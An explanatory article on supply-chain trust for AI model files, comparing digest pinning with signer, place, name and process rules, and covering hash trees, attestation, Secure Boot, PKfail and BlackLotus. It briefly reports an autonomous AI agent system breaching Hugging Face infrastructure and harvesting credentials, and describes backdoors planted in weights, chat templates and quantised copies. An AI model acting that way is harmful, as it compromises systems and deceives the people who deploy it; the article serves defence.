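# Provenance and origin-based trust for AI model weights, adapters and inference code

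## What a deployed model consists of and how its files are checked

A deployed AI model is a collection of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers that training produced. A server also needs files for converting text to numbers and back, files that describe the network's shape, and several layers of ordinary software to do the arithmetic. Different parties make these files, and an organisation that runs a model usually downloads most of them from someone else, so it needs a rule for which files its machines may load.

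The rules for accepting files fall into two types. Under digest pinning, an organisation keeps a list of cryptographic fingerprints of the files it has approved, and its machines reject all others. Under origin-based trust, the machines accept any file from an approved source, which might be a signer, a protected disk volume, a repository or a documented build process. Phones and computers have long applied both types of rule to their own operating systems. Choosing between the two is harder for models, mainly because the files are so large and so many parties handle them.

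### What a model server loads

An organisation that serves a language model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit form holds 140 GB of weights, because each parameter occupies two bytes. One such model is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, was released in a 16-bit format and can also run in 8 or 4 bits. The copy in PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* has 42 files. Thirty are weight files ("shards") of up to 4.7 GB each. Their sizes sum to about 131 in the page's units, which fits 140 GB if those units are 2^30 bytes. The other twelve files total less than 20 MB and include a licence, configuration files, tokenizer data and an index of which shard holds which weights.

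The organisation also keeps a 4-bit copy of the model, made by a third party, for cheaper hardware. Every week it retrains all 50 of its adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the base model's behaviour. One container image holds the software. Each of these is an artifact, meaning any file or set of files that a deployment loads.

| Artifact | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
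|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hold the trained parameters | The developer, or a third-party quantiser for a low-bit copy |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered units the model works on, and turns output back into text | The developer; quantisers often re-upload it |
| Configuration | Gives the network's dimensions and default generation settings | The developer or the quantiser |
| Chat template | Lays out a conversation as the single text the model expects | The developer or the quantiser |
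| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights to the base model | The operator, or an outside fine-tuner |
| Loader code | Builds the network in memory and fills in the weights | The engine's maintainers, sometimes the model's publisher |
| Inference engine | Runs the model and answers requests | An open-source project or a vendor |
| Container image | Bundles the engine with its libraries and system files | The operator, a vendor or the cloud provider |
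| Drivers | Let the software use the GPU | The chip maker, often by way of the cloud provider |

Model hubs such as Hugging Face do not appear in the last column because they mostly store and deliver what others upload. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, separates producers, consumers and distributors in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). It also points out that anyone who fine-tunes or converts a model is both a consumer and a producer. The organisation that offers a model may not have developed it. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue page *llama 3.3 70b instruct* offers Meta's model with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. Quantised copies come from many publishers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format common for running models locally. The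 198 that held weight files came from 61 publishers.

One such third-party copy, Unsloth AI's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-bnb-4bit*, has eight shards and 39.5 GB of weights. Its main configuration file is 1.56 kB, compared with 873 bytes in PaddleNLP's listing, and its generation settings file is 234 bytes, compared with 189. Fingerprints of the 16-bit release therefore can't be used to check this copy's weights or its configuration.

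The small files deserve more attention than their size suggests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats adapters, tokenizers, inference servers, loading scripts and packages as one supply chain, and notes that a manipulated tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split before the model processes them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that GGUF files store the chat template with the weights, and that engines evaluate the template before inference starts. Some repositories also supply their own loader code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found such code for about 1% to 4% of the models on Hugging Face, OpenCSG and ModelScope, and for all of those on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. Small files also change after release. For example, the change history that Protect AI, a model-security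 company, lists for a Llama 70B repository includes later edits to the configuration, tokenizer settings, generation settings and chat template.

### Hash functions and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits for a 189-byte settings file and 256 bits for a 4.7 GB shard. Change one bit of the file and the digest comes out completely different. There are far more possible files than digests, so different files with the same digest must exist. What matters is whether anyone can find them. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two properties that bear on this:

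- Second-preimage resistance: given one particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both.

An attacker who wants to replace a shard that Meta has already published needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest as Meta's. A collision, which is any two files with the same digest, is enough when the attacker makes both files. For example, a publisher could prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same digest, submit the clean one for review and then deliver the backdoored one.

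Finding a collision is easier than finding a second preimage. For SHA-256, Dang puts the work of finding a collision at about 2^128 operations. A second preimage gets somewhat easier to find as the file grows. For a file of $n$ bits, the formula in NIST's *Hash Functions* gives a strength of $256 - \log_2(n/512)$ bits, which is about 225 bits for a single 140 GB file (about 1.12 trillion bits). Both tasks are far beyond any known computer. Some old software still uses hash functions that don't offer this protection. Dang gives SHA-1 less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

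Hashing a large model is slow because an ordinary hash works through the file from start to end, and each step needs the result of the step before. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. If that file held four bytes per parameter, hashing 140 GB at the same speed would take nine or ten minutes.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, allows the hashing to run in parallel. The software cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then hashes the digests together in pairs and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. A change in any block changes the root. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, 140 GB makes about 17 million blocks and a tree 25 levels high. After an edit to one block, the software has to recompute only the 25 or so digests on the path from that block to the root.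 A machine that has a trusted root can also check a single block using 25 neighbouring digests, without reading the rest of the file.

On a GPU, the fastest of Gan and Ghodsi's tree designs was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary CPU hashing, with the largest gain for SHA-3. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, and for that hash the speedup across all their designs was 1.1 to 30 times. They tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, so the benefit at 70 billion parameters is only a reasonable guess.

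### Signatures and certificates

A digest helps only someone who already has the right value to compare it with. With public-key signatures, a verifier needs only the signer's public key to check every file the signer issues, including future ones. The signer creates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and distributes the public one. To sign a file, the signer hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. The verifier hashes the file again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the digest. It is infeasible to produce a signature that passes this check without the private key. For a release of 42 files, the signer normally signs a single manifest, which lists the files with their digests.

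The signature depends on the file's hash, so two files with the same hash would share a valid signature. Dang therefore rates a hash function's strength for signing by its collision resistance, which is 128 bits for SHA-256, even though SHA-256's second-preimage resistance is higher.

A public key doesn't show whose it is, so the verifier has to learn that another way. A certificate is a signed statement from a third party, the certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person, company or account. A verifier who relies on the certificate trusts the authority to have checked this. Traditional signing keys and certificates remain valid for a long time, and CoSAI warns that a leaked key lets an attacker sign malicious files. CoSAI describes short-lived certificates as an alternative, as in Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore ties the signature to an identity that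 the signer proves by logging in to an existing account, and it records signatures in a transparency log, a public append-only record. Short-lived certificates make a stolen key useful for much less time, but an attacker could steal the signer's login account instead.

### What a matching digest establishes

When a file's digest matches the expected value, the bytes that the checker read are, for all practical purposes, the same bytes from which that value was computed. The match does not show that the file is safe or that the person who computed the value was honest. It is also only as trustworthy as the route by which the checker received the expected value. A digest printed beside the download link protects against a damaged download but offers little protection against whoever runs the website.

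It also matters which files are checked. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper about planting backdoors in models that look up stored memory, describes an attack that alters six tensors (blocks of weights) in the part of a Qwen model that blends the looked-up memory into the computation. The attack leaves the memory table untouched, so a check on the table alone would have missed it. The paper also describes a verifier that recomputes the digest of every file in a signed release before loading. This verifier accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. According to the paper, even this full check cannot detect files that were malicious when the producer signed them, a compromised signing system or build pipeline, or changes made after verification.

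It is easy to leave a gap between checking a file and loading it by accident. A program may hash the file at some path, find a match, and then have an inference library open the same path again. Anyone who can write to the disk can swap the file between the two reads. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids the second read. It first requires the set of file names to match the approved manifest, then verifies each file's bytes in memory and builds the model from those same bytes. CoSAI advises verifying files right after download and ideally again just before loading, which narrows the gap without closing it. Gan and Ghodsi hash the weights after loading them into GPU memory. Their model check covers only the weights, so the tokenizer, configuration and chat template need a separate check.

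A digest mismatch is weak evidence of harm. Hubs commonly distribute models in safetensors, a weights-only format, and *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) describes how local inference frameworks often convert them into their own formats. The converted file has a new digest even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Who might interfere with the files

The simplest adversary has no role in making or hosting the files but alters them in transit or in storage. Gan and Ghodsi's threat model includes attackers on the network between the hub and the user, and attackers with access to the user's own storage. Digests work well against both, as long as the attacker cannot also edit the list of expected digests.

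A dishonest or compromised host is harder to guard against, since it controls the files and anything published next to them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure through a malicious dataset and harvested credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it verified its container images and published packages as clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the intruders lacked write access. CoSAI claims that producers' signatures completely eliminate the risk of a distributor altering a model. This seems right for alteration, provided the organisation got the producer's key from somewhere other than the host. However, a host can still hold back an update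 or serve an old version whose signature remains valid.

A dishonest publisher makes the harmful file in the first place, so every digest matches and every signature verifies. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who quantises a model and plants a backdoor in the 4-bit copy can sign it just as validly as an honest quantiser would. The organisation with the 70-billion-parameter model is exposed to this risk because Meta's signature on the original weights does not cover the copy that a third party made from them.

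The last threat is an insider. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, and they use such cases to argue for checking models before every use. Those checks would catch an insider who can only write to storage, but not one with a signing key, who can produce files that pass as the organisation's own. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, partly because an insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication, but early signing helps only if that insider cannot also sign.

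### The upkeep of a list

Pinning digests for the base model takes little work, since each release needs only 42 digests, or a single digest of the manifest. The container image needs one digest per build. Adapters need many more, because retraining fifty of them weekly produces 50 × 52 = 2,600 new weight files a year. A person or an automated process has to approve each file's digest and deliver it to every server before the adapter can load. If each adapter also has a configuration file that changes with it, the number of digests doubles.

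An organisation can trust the adapters' signer by installing one public key once, however many adapters there are. But its servers will then also load anything else signed with the matching private key, including files signed by a thief who has copied it.

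## Trusting a file by its content and trusting it by its origin

An operator can check adapters against a list of approved digests or check their signatures against the signer's public key. When first installed, a list of fifty digests and the signer's key can admit exactly the same files. The two policies differ mainly in how they treat files that don't exist yet.

### Five acceptance rules

Write $x$ for the bytes of a file and $H$ for a hash function such as SHA-256. Under digest pinning, the operator keeps a fixed set $S$ of digests, and a machine accepts $x$ if

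$$H(x) \in S.$$

Under a signer rule, the operator keeps a set $K$ of public keys. The file arrives with a signature $\sigma$, and the machine accepts $x$ if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k, H(x), \sigma) = \text{true for some } k \in K.$$

The other three rules depend on facts outside the file. A place rule accepts $x$ if the machine read it from a protected volume. A name rule accepts whatever a registry serves under a given name. A process rule accepts $x$ if a trusted party has signed a statement that process $P$ made $x$ from inputs $I$, and the operator approves of both $P$ and $I$. CoSAI uses nearly the same wording for one of its three kinds of signed claim.

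| Rule | What the policy names | Future files it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Digest pinning | Digests | None |
| Signer | Public keys | Anything a key holder signs |
| Place | A volume | None if the policy gives the volume's root digest; otherwise whatever an authorised writer or signer puts there |
| Name | A registry and a name | Anything the registry later serves under that name |
| Process | A process, its inputs and the party that vouches for them | Any output of the process, if the policy leaves the inputs open |

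Most of the origin rules use hashes. A signature check takes $H(x)$ as an input, a protected volume typically has a hash tree, and a provenance statement identifies its file by digest. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes a security module that treats a file's origin as unchangeable, yet the values it checks include root hashes, file digests and signatures. Only the name rule can work without hashing the file, and then it depends entirely on the registry and the connection to it.

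A rule can use a hash without being content-based. A policy that specifies a volume by its root digest accepts one fixed set of bytes, which amounts to digest pinning for a whole disk. If the policy instead specifies the key that signs root digests, the key holder can later issue a different volume and the machine will accept it. A process rule can be closed or open in the same way. If process $P$ always produces the same bytes from the same inputs, a policy that fixes both $P$ and the inputs $I$ accepts exactly one file, provided the statement is true.

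### Allowlists on ordinary computers

Administrators of ordinary computers already choose among these rules when they set up application whitelisting (also called allowlisting), which lets approved programs run and blocks all others. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares five attributes that a whitelist can use.

The simplest way to approve files is by path, which approves everything in a folder. The paper calls this very weak by itself, because a malicious file will run if someone puts it in the folder. It is stronger when only authorised administrators can write there. Filenames are worse, since an infected or replaced file keeps its name. File size adds little, because attackers can make a malicious file the same length as the original.

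The other two attributes are the publisher's identity and the cryptographic hash. A list of publishers needs an update only when the organisation adds a publisher or a publisher changes its key, but it allows all of a publisher's programs, including old versions with known vulnerabilities. A hash identifies a file regardless of its name or location, but every patch changes it, so the organisation has to add new hashes to keep software working and remove old ones to stop vulnerable versions from running.

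Sedgewick and colleagues generally favour checking both publisher and hash, but warn about the upkeep. When a patch arrives, they recommend checking its signature and then adding its hash to the allowlist. The organisation with fifty adapters could automate this with a weekly job that verifies fifty signatures, adds fifty hashes and deletes the previous fifty. A rule that checks only the signer would still accept last week's adapters, because their signatures still verify.

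Some vendor shortcuts turn a digest list into an origin rule. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, many products let an administrator name a "trusted updater", such as patch-management software, and automatically approve any file it adds or modifies. The machine still tests whether $H(x) \in S$, but $S$ grows whenever the updater writes a file, so the administrator is in effect trusting the updater. An operator who imports a vendor's digest list without looking at it is similarly trusting the vendor.

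The first version of a list can also be wrong. One way to build it is to scan a clean machine, which the guide defines as one that no end user has ever accessed. A scan of any other machine may approve malware already on it. An operator who starts a digest list by hashing the files already on a working model server takes the same risk.

### Identity and inspection

People call both digest checks and malware scans "content-based", but a digest check establishes that $x$ is one particular file, while content inspection examines what $x$ contains or does. For example, a scanner might look for executable code in a model file, or a tester might run the model on a set of prompts. Inspection can judge a file that nobody has seen before, which a digest check cannot. But it can pass a harmful file or reject a harmless one, even when it works as designed.

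Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, used this distinction to criticize trusted computing, specifically remote attestation, in which a machine sends another party hardware-signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The standard form of this evidence is a chain of signed hashes. They objected that a hash identifies the running program, but the other party wants to know how that program behaves and has to take the vendor's word for it.

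They proposed running programs inside a trusted virtual machine that checks behaviour directly, and they built a prototype by modifying Java's virtual machine. In one test, two computers used a simplified version of the Gnutella file-sharing protocol. The remote party supplied a small program that checked whether the client's outgoing messages gave its own network address and offered only files it had. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the checks.

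Even this design needed identity checks. Haldar and colleagues used signed hashes to show the remote party that the virtual machine and its standard libraries were genuine. They also depended on Java's portable code format, which preserves a program's types and structure and so makes it easier to analyse. Model weights have no comparable structure. CoSAI calls models inherently opaque, and a set of test prompts could easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase. The approach therefore seems better suited to the loader and inference engine than to the weights.

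An operator can also use identity to avoid repeating an inspection. The operator tests a file once and adds its digest to $S$, and from then on each server only has to compute a hash. If the test missed a problem, the servers will keep accepting the file.

### The attestation debate of 2004

Several researchers argued in 2004 that lists of hashes could not keep up with ordinary software. Haldar and colleagues pointed out that a program often has several patches and users can apply any subset of them in any order. With $n$ independent patches there are $2^n$ subsets, so twenty patches allow more than a million versions of one program. Users may also put off security patches so that their machines still match the list.

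Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also worried about market power and privacy. They argued that a company that can vet only a few configurations will probably choose the mainstream ones and shut out users of Linux or OpenOffice. A full report of a machine's software also helps attackers. Some data is encrypted so that it opens only under one exact configuration, so a routine patch can lock the owner out.

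Their alternative was to attest to properties, such as strict separation between running programs. A trusted third party evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate that it has the property. The machine then shows that its configuration has such a certificate. One version uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that would convince the other party without revealing the configuration. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) noted that the proposal shared Haldar's aim of hiding system details, but relied on translating between properties and configurations. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM, 2004) gave the translation to a proxy, which receives the hashes, looks up the certificates and passes on only the properties.

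In property-based attestation, the party checking the machine keeps a set $K$ of certifiers' keys instead of a set $S$ of good configurations, so it applies a signer rule to statements about digests. Certifiers still have to evaluate the configurations, but one certifier can do this for many users. Sadeghi and Stüble acknowledge that determining a configuration's properties is in practice "difficult, if not impossible", and their paper does not cover how to do it. They also have no neat way to withdraw a certificate after someone discovers a bug, and they describe the option of short validity periods as simple but unsatisfying.

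The case against hash lists is weaker for a fleet of model servers than for the world's personal computers. Poritz and colleagues grant that hash-based attestation can be practical and efficient when machines are fairly stable and share a few configurations, as on a company network. They add that privacy and vendor lock-in may not be problems there either. Adapters also need not lengthen the list as quickly as patches do. If they stay in separate files, the list needs one digest per adapter, however many combinations the servers load. But merging adapters into the base weights makes each combination a new file that needs its own digest.

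### The argument for trusting an origin

The case for accepting whatever a trusted source releases has four premises:

1. Operators cannot review every file.
2. Files change too often to list.
3. The source reviews what it releases.
4. Nobody can impersonate the source.

The first two are reasons to give up on a list, and the last two are reasons to think the source's approval can replace it.

Premise 1 is true of weights, since nobody can read 140 GB of numbers. But an operator can pin a file without reviewing it. Pinning still ensures that every server runs the same bytes as yesterday, and that nobody can swap the file unnoticed between the operator's trials and production. Premise 3 is also weaker for weights because the source can't read them either, although a developer knows how it trained them.

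Premise 2 is less convincing for models than for desktop software, because the organisation's 2,600 adapter files a year come to about seven a day, which a script can handle. The better argument against lists is that they cause outages and take up staff time. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that a machine may block freshly patched software as unknown, and that organisations will need dedicated staff to maintain the system. Automation relieves much of this, but if a script adds every validly signed file without further checks, the list accepts the same new files as the signer's key would. The operator still has a record of what was added and can remove it, which is useful but much weaker than approving each file.

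Premise 3 looks like the weakest of the four. A signature shows who released a file, not whether anyone examined it. Poritz and colleagues similarly note that a user may trust a distributor to state which binaries belong to which product, but not to certify that they are secure. CoSAI likewise says that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The organisation produces the adapters itself, so the premise holds for them only if its pipeline tests each one before signing. If the pipeline signs whatever training produces, the servers will trust untested adapters.

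One argument for origin rules is that signers have reputations to lose. CoSAI makes this point about signed claims, saying that a consumer who discovers a false one can trust that signer less in future. This gives an established developer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help whoever has already loaded the bad file, and an anonymous account that uploads quantised models has little reputation to lose.

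Premise 4 is true in the narrow sense that nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key, but impersonators can deceive the certificate authority instead. A blog post, *Bought, not stolen*, relays Microsoft's account of a group it calls Fox Tempest, which used fake identities and impersonated companies to get genuine certificates from Microsoft's own code-signing service. Customers paid roughly $5,000 to $9,000 to have malware signed. The malware passed the certificate check because the certificates were real, and the service had failed to detect the false identities of the people requesting them.

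A rule that accepts any file with a valid certificate would have let that malware in, but a rule that accepts only a particular key, obtained directly from the signer, would have blocked it. To get past the second rule, an attacker would have to steal or misuse that key. Sedgewick and colleagues also describe cross-signing, in which the vendor and the organisation each sign an application. If machines require both signatures, a vendor's new release cannot run until the organisation has approved it.

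All four premises can hold for the organisation's own adapters, because it controls both the testing and the key. They are much harder to defend for a 4-bit copy from a third party that the organisation knows only by account name.

### Five test cases

Suppose the organisation has approved one release of its 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows how four of the rules treat five other files. The first four files are accompanied by any signatures and provenance statements issued for them. The fifth contains the approved weights, which someone has republished unchanged under a new name, without the original signature or statement, and signed with a key the organisation does not trust.

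| File | Digest pinning | Signer | Name | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes from an untrusted mirror | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| New bytes from a trusted signer | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts if the registry serves them under the approved name | Accepts if an approved statement covers them |
| The same weights in another format | Rejects | Rejects, unless a trusted key signed the new file | Accepts if the registry serves it under the approved name | Accepts if the operator approved the conversion |
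| An older signed release | Accepts if its digest is still listed | Accepts | Accepts if the registry serves it under the approved name | Accepts if its inputs are still approved |
| A renamed fork with identical bytes | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The table omits the place rule because it works the same way in every case. The machine accepts a file if it is on the protected volume, so whoever puts files on the volume decides which ones the machine accepts.

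The name rule does worst with the mirror, because it rejects bytes that are identical to the approved ones. CoSAI notes that a consumer can verify a signed model however it arrived, and a post on the blog Educated Guesswork makes the same point about software packages, which a developer can sign and then host on someone else's site. This is convenient for a 140 GB download, because the organisation can use the nearest copy.

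A signer rule accepts a new file signed with a trusted key, without checking whether it is this week's adapter or something a thief signed with a stolen key. Digest pinning blocks both until someone updates the list of approved digests.

Converting a model to another format changes the file's bytes, so the old digest and signature no longer match. CoSAI observes that hubs may offer one model in several formats. A single signed manifest can cover them all, and the consumer checks only the files it uses. This works if the producer made the conversions. If someone else did, a process rule can link the new file to the approved one. An operator could also hash the weight values in a fixed order and ignore the packaging, but rounding the weights to 4 bits would change that digest.

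The signer rule is open to rollback, in which an attacker replaces the current file with an older one that is still validly signed. To guard against this, the operator can require a minimum version number, as long as the signature covers that number. With a digest list, the operator has to delete the old entry, which is easy to forget. Property-based systems are also open to rollback. Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues (2009) proposed a defence that they describe as secure even if the owner of the machine's security chip is untrustworthy.

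Digest pinning recognises the approved weights under any name, so it can also expose a supposedly new model as a relabelled copy, but changing a single bit defeats that comparison. CoSAI argues that if a producer signs everything it releases, signing prevents others from passing off their models as that producer's. It doesn't prevent a forker from signing someone else's weights as its own work. The signature will verify, because it proves only that the forker signed the file.

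## Trust anchors and the chain of verified boot

A machine can use a certificate to verify a signer's public key, but the certificate is also signed, so the machine needs the certificate authority's key to check it. Each further certificate needs another key, so the machine eventually has to accept some key or digest without further proof, and this is its trust anchor. Digest pinning has the same limit, because the machine must either accept its list of approved digests without proof or check the list against something else.

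Attackers must not be able to change a trust anchor or the code that uses it, though the anchor itself can be public. Computers therefore keep their first anchor below the operating system. On many Intel machines, Boot Guard checks the firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. The firmware-security company Binarly (2025) notes that this hash is hard to update once set. That stops an attacker from replacing it, but it also makes recovery hard if the private key leaks, as happened to Boot Guard keys that several vendors were using in 2023.

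### From the firmware to the root volume

Most PCs and servers start with UEFI firmware, and UEFI's Secure Boot feature decides which programs may run before the operating system. Microsoft (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys and lists, all stored in the firmware:

- The platform key usually belongs to the hardware maker. Its holder can change the key-exchange keys.
- Key-exchange keys belong to Microsoft and often the hardware maker. Their holders can change the two lists below.
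- The allowed list, called db, contains certificates and digests of programs that may run.
- The forbidden list, called dbx, contains certificates and digests of programs that may not.

The firmware runs a boot program if db, the allowed list, covers it and dbx, the forbidden list, does not. The allowed list can combine digest pinning with a signer rule, but in practice most programs are allowed through certificates. The security company ESET explains that most manufacturers install Microsoft's certificates at the factory, so Microsoft effectively decides what most machines can boot.

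On a Linux server, the chain of trust then continues as follows:

1. The firmware checks the shim, a small bootloader that Microsoft has signed. The shim contains a certificate from the Linux distributor.
2. The shim uses that certificate to check the main bootloader, usually GRUB 2.
3. GRUB checks the kernel against the same certificate.
4. The kernel unpacks the initial file system (initramfs), a small set of programs that finds and mounts the real disk.
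5. The initramfs mounts the root volume, which holds the rest of the operating system.

The shim exists because every distributor builds its own bootloaders and updates them often. Microsoft signs the shim once, and the distributor can then sign new versions of GRUB and the kernel without asking Microsoft again.

On most Linux distributions, the chain of signatures ends at the kernel. Each machine usually builds its own initramfs, so no distributor's signature covers it, and the root volume is an ordinary writable disk. *Towards better Code Integrity on Linux*, a set of Microsoft slides about its Azure servers, describes a way to extend verification to both. Microsoft puts the kernel and initramfs in one signed file, a unified kernel image, and the initramfs contains the root hash of the root volume's hash tree. The kernel checks that hash before mounting the volume, and its dm-verity feature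 checks each block against the tree as programs read it.

The kernel can also narrow what it trusts at each step. The Linux kernel documentation describes a start-up policy that trusts only the initramfs. Once the initramfs has mounted the root volume, it activates a policy that trusts that volume.

### Android's single key and rollback index

Android phones have a simpler chain, because one company usually controls all the system software. Under Android Verified Boot, the phone holds the manufacturer's public key in protected storage. The bootloader uses this key to check a signed structure. That structure contains the digest of the boot partition, which holds the kernel, and the root hash of the much larger system partition. If the owner unlocks the bootloader, the phone erases the user's data and then starts unverified software with a warning. Some models let the owner install a different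 key and lock the phone again, which makes the owner's key the trust anchor.

The signed structure also contains a rollback index, a number the manufacturer raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The phone records the highest index it has accepted, in storage that the operating system can't rewrite, and refuses any image with a lower one. It normally raises the stored index only after the new version has started successfully, so that it can still start the old version if the update fails.

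A minimum version prevents rollback across reboots only if it is stored persistently. The Linux policy module described above also has a minimum version, but the kernel does not keep it between boots, so it returns to 0.0.0 at every restart. An attacker with an old signed policy then has a short time in which to install it, and the documentation advises administrators to load the current policy as soon as possible.

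### Measured boot

Secure Boot and Android Verified Boot are both forms of verified boot, which refuses to run code that fails a check. Measured boot runs the code regardless but records its digest in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its virtual equivalent. The TPM has a few registers that software can't set to a chosen value. Before starting a component $x$, the previous component sends $H(x)$ to the TPM, which updates a register $R$:

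$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(x))$$

The TPM joins the two values end to end, written $\|$, before hashing them. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they ran. Malware that starts late can add digests but can't erase the earlier ones, since it would have to find an input that returns the register to the expected value. Measured boot also needs an anchor, because the code that makes the first measurement must be trusted to record it correctly.

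These records have no effect until something uses them. One use is to lock a disk so that the TPM releases the decryption key only if the registers hold the expected values. If someone alters an earlier part of the boot process, later parts can't read the disk. The TPM can also sign the register values for remote attestation.

Like digest pinning, measured boot is stricter than a signer rule and harder to maintain. A reader commenting on *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) warns that just replacing the firmware's certificates can change the measurements that unlock a disk, and recommends having the recovery keys at hand.

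### The kernel's own keys

Once the kernel is running, it has to determine which additional code it can load. This matters on GPU servers because NVIDIA's driver includes kernel modules that don't come with the kernel. Linux keeps the public keys it trusts in several keyrings, each with its own rules for adding keys.

| Keyring | Who can add a key | What its keys can authorise in the standard kernel |
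|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Whoever builds the kernel, and nobody after that | Kernel modules, security policies and keys for the secondary keyring |
| Secondary | An administrator, if a key that the kernel already trusts has signed the new one | Kernel modules, if the kernel's builder enabled this |
| Platform | The kernel, which copies keys from the firmware's allowed list at start-up | A replacement kernel that the running one starts directly |
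| Machine | Someone who enrols a machine-owner key during boot, if the kernel's builder and the owner both allow it | The same as the secondary keyring, to which it is linked |

The shim manages machine-owner keys, which let an administrator add a signer without changing the firmware's allowed list. Enrolling a key normally requires someone at the machine's console. If the machine keyring is disabled, these keys go into the platform keyring, where they can be used for fewer purposes.

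The platform keyring is separate because it usually contains Microsoft's certificates. An operator may trust Microsoft to approve bootloaders but not want every program Microsoft approves to be a possible source of kernel modules. Some distributions relax this separation, so whether it applies depends on the kernel's settings.

For the GPU driver, the operator can use modules signed by the distributor, or build the modules and sign them with a machine-owner key. The second option is convenient, but if the build tool leaves the private key on the server, anyone with root access can sign a module that the kernel will accept. Microsoft's slides suggest a third option, where the administrator adds the driver maker's key, signed by a key the kernel already trusts, to the secondary keyring. The server then needs no private key, but it will accept every module the driver maker signs.

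### PKfail: a test key in shipped products

The machine accepts its trust anchor without proof, so it can't detect a bad one. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) describes such a failure involving the platform key. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware code to many manufacturers, included a test platform key and expected the manufacturers to replace it, but many didn't. Although the certificates were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", the firmware didn't check the labels.

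Someone then published the private half of one test key on GitHub, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. With that key and privileged access to an affected machine, an attacker could authorise a new key-exchange key and use it to add malware to the allowed list. Each change would pass the firmware's signature check, because the right key had authorised it.

Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade or so and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10% of them. It identified 22 such keys and almost 850 affected devices. The leaked key was in gaming laptops and server motherboards. Its certificate expired in 2021, but Binarly still found the key in firmware from June 2024.

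Binarly sells firmware scanning, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but others can easily check for the keys themselves. Binarly also opened a free checking service, and Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images uploaded to it contained an untrusted key. That is 7.8%; Pagani's figure of 8.5% seems to come from dividing by the number of safe images instead of the total. People chose what to upload, so neither percentage gives the rate for all machines.

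The industry had known about the problem since 2016, when the problem received its first public vulnerability number. In 2019, a Linux firmware-update service began searching images for the warning labels, but the search missed compressed keys. Fixing the problem requires replacing the key on each machine. CERT/CC, a US vulnerability-coordination centre, points owners to firmware updates and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the key.

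### BlackLotus: a valid signature on a vulnerable program

Secure Boot can also fail when only the rightful owners hold the keys. ESET (2023) found that BlackLotus, a bootkit (malware that runs before the operating system), worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot on. Sellers had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since October 2022.

BlackLotus included an old copy of Microsoft's boot manager with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The firmware still ran this copy because its signature was valid and dbx did not list it. The attackers used the flaw to run their own code early enough in the boot process to add their key to the shim's machine-owner list. They no longer needed the flaw after that, because a genuine, Microsoft-signed shim accepted their bootkit, whose signature matched the enrolled key.

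Updating Windows didn't help, because the update replaced the boot manager on the disk but didn't make the machine refuse the old one, so attackers could roll back to it. Measured boot would have detected the switch, and the changed measurements could have brought up a recovery screen for BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, and alerted the owner. To avoid this, the installer turned off BitLocker before changing the boot files, which it could do because the attackers already had administrator rights.

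Revoking the old boot managers could stop recovery disks, installation media and backups from booting, because they contained the same files. Microsoft made its later BlackLotus protections opt-in for administrators and warned that even reformatting the disk would not undo the revocations. In July 2026, more than three years after the bootkit became public, ESET wrote that Microsoft would "soon" add to dbx the 2011 certificate used to sign the old boot managers.

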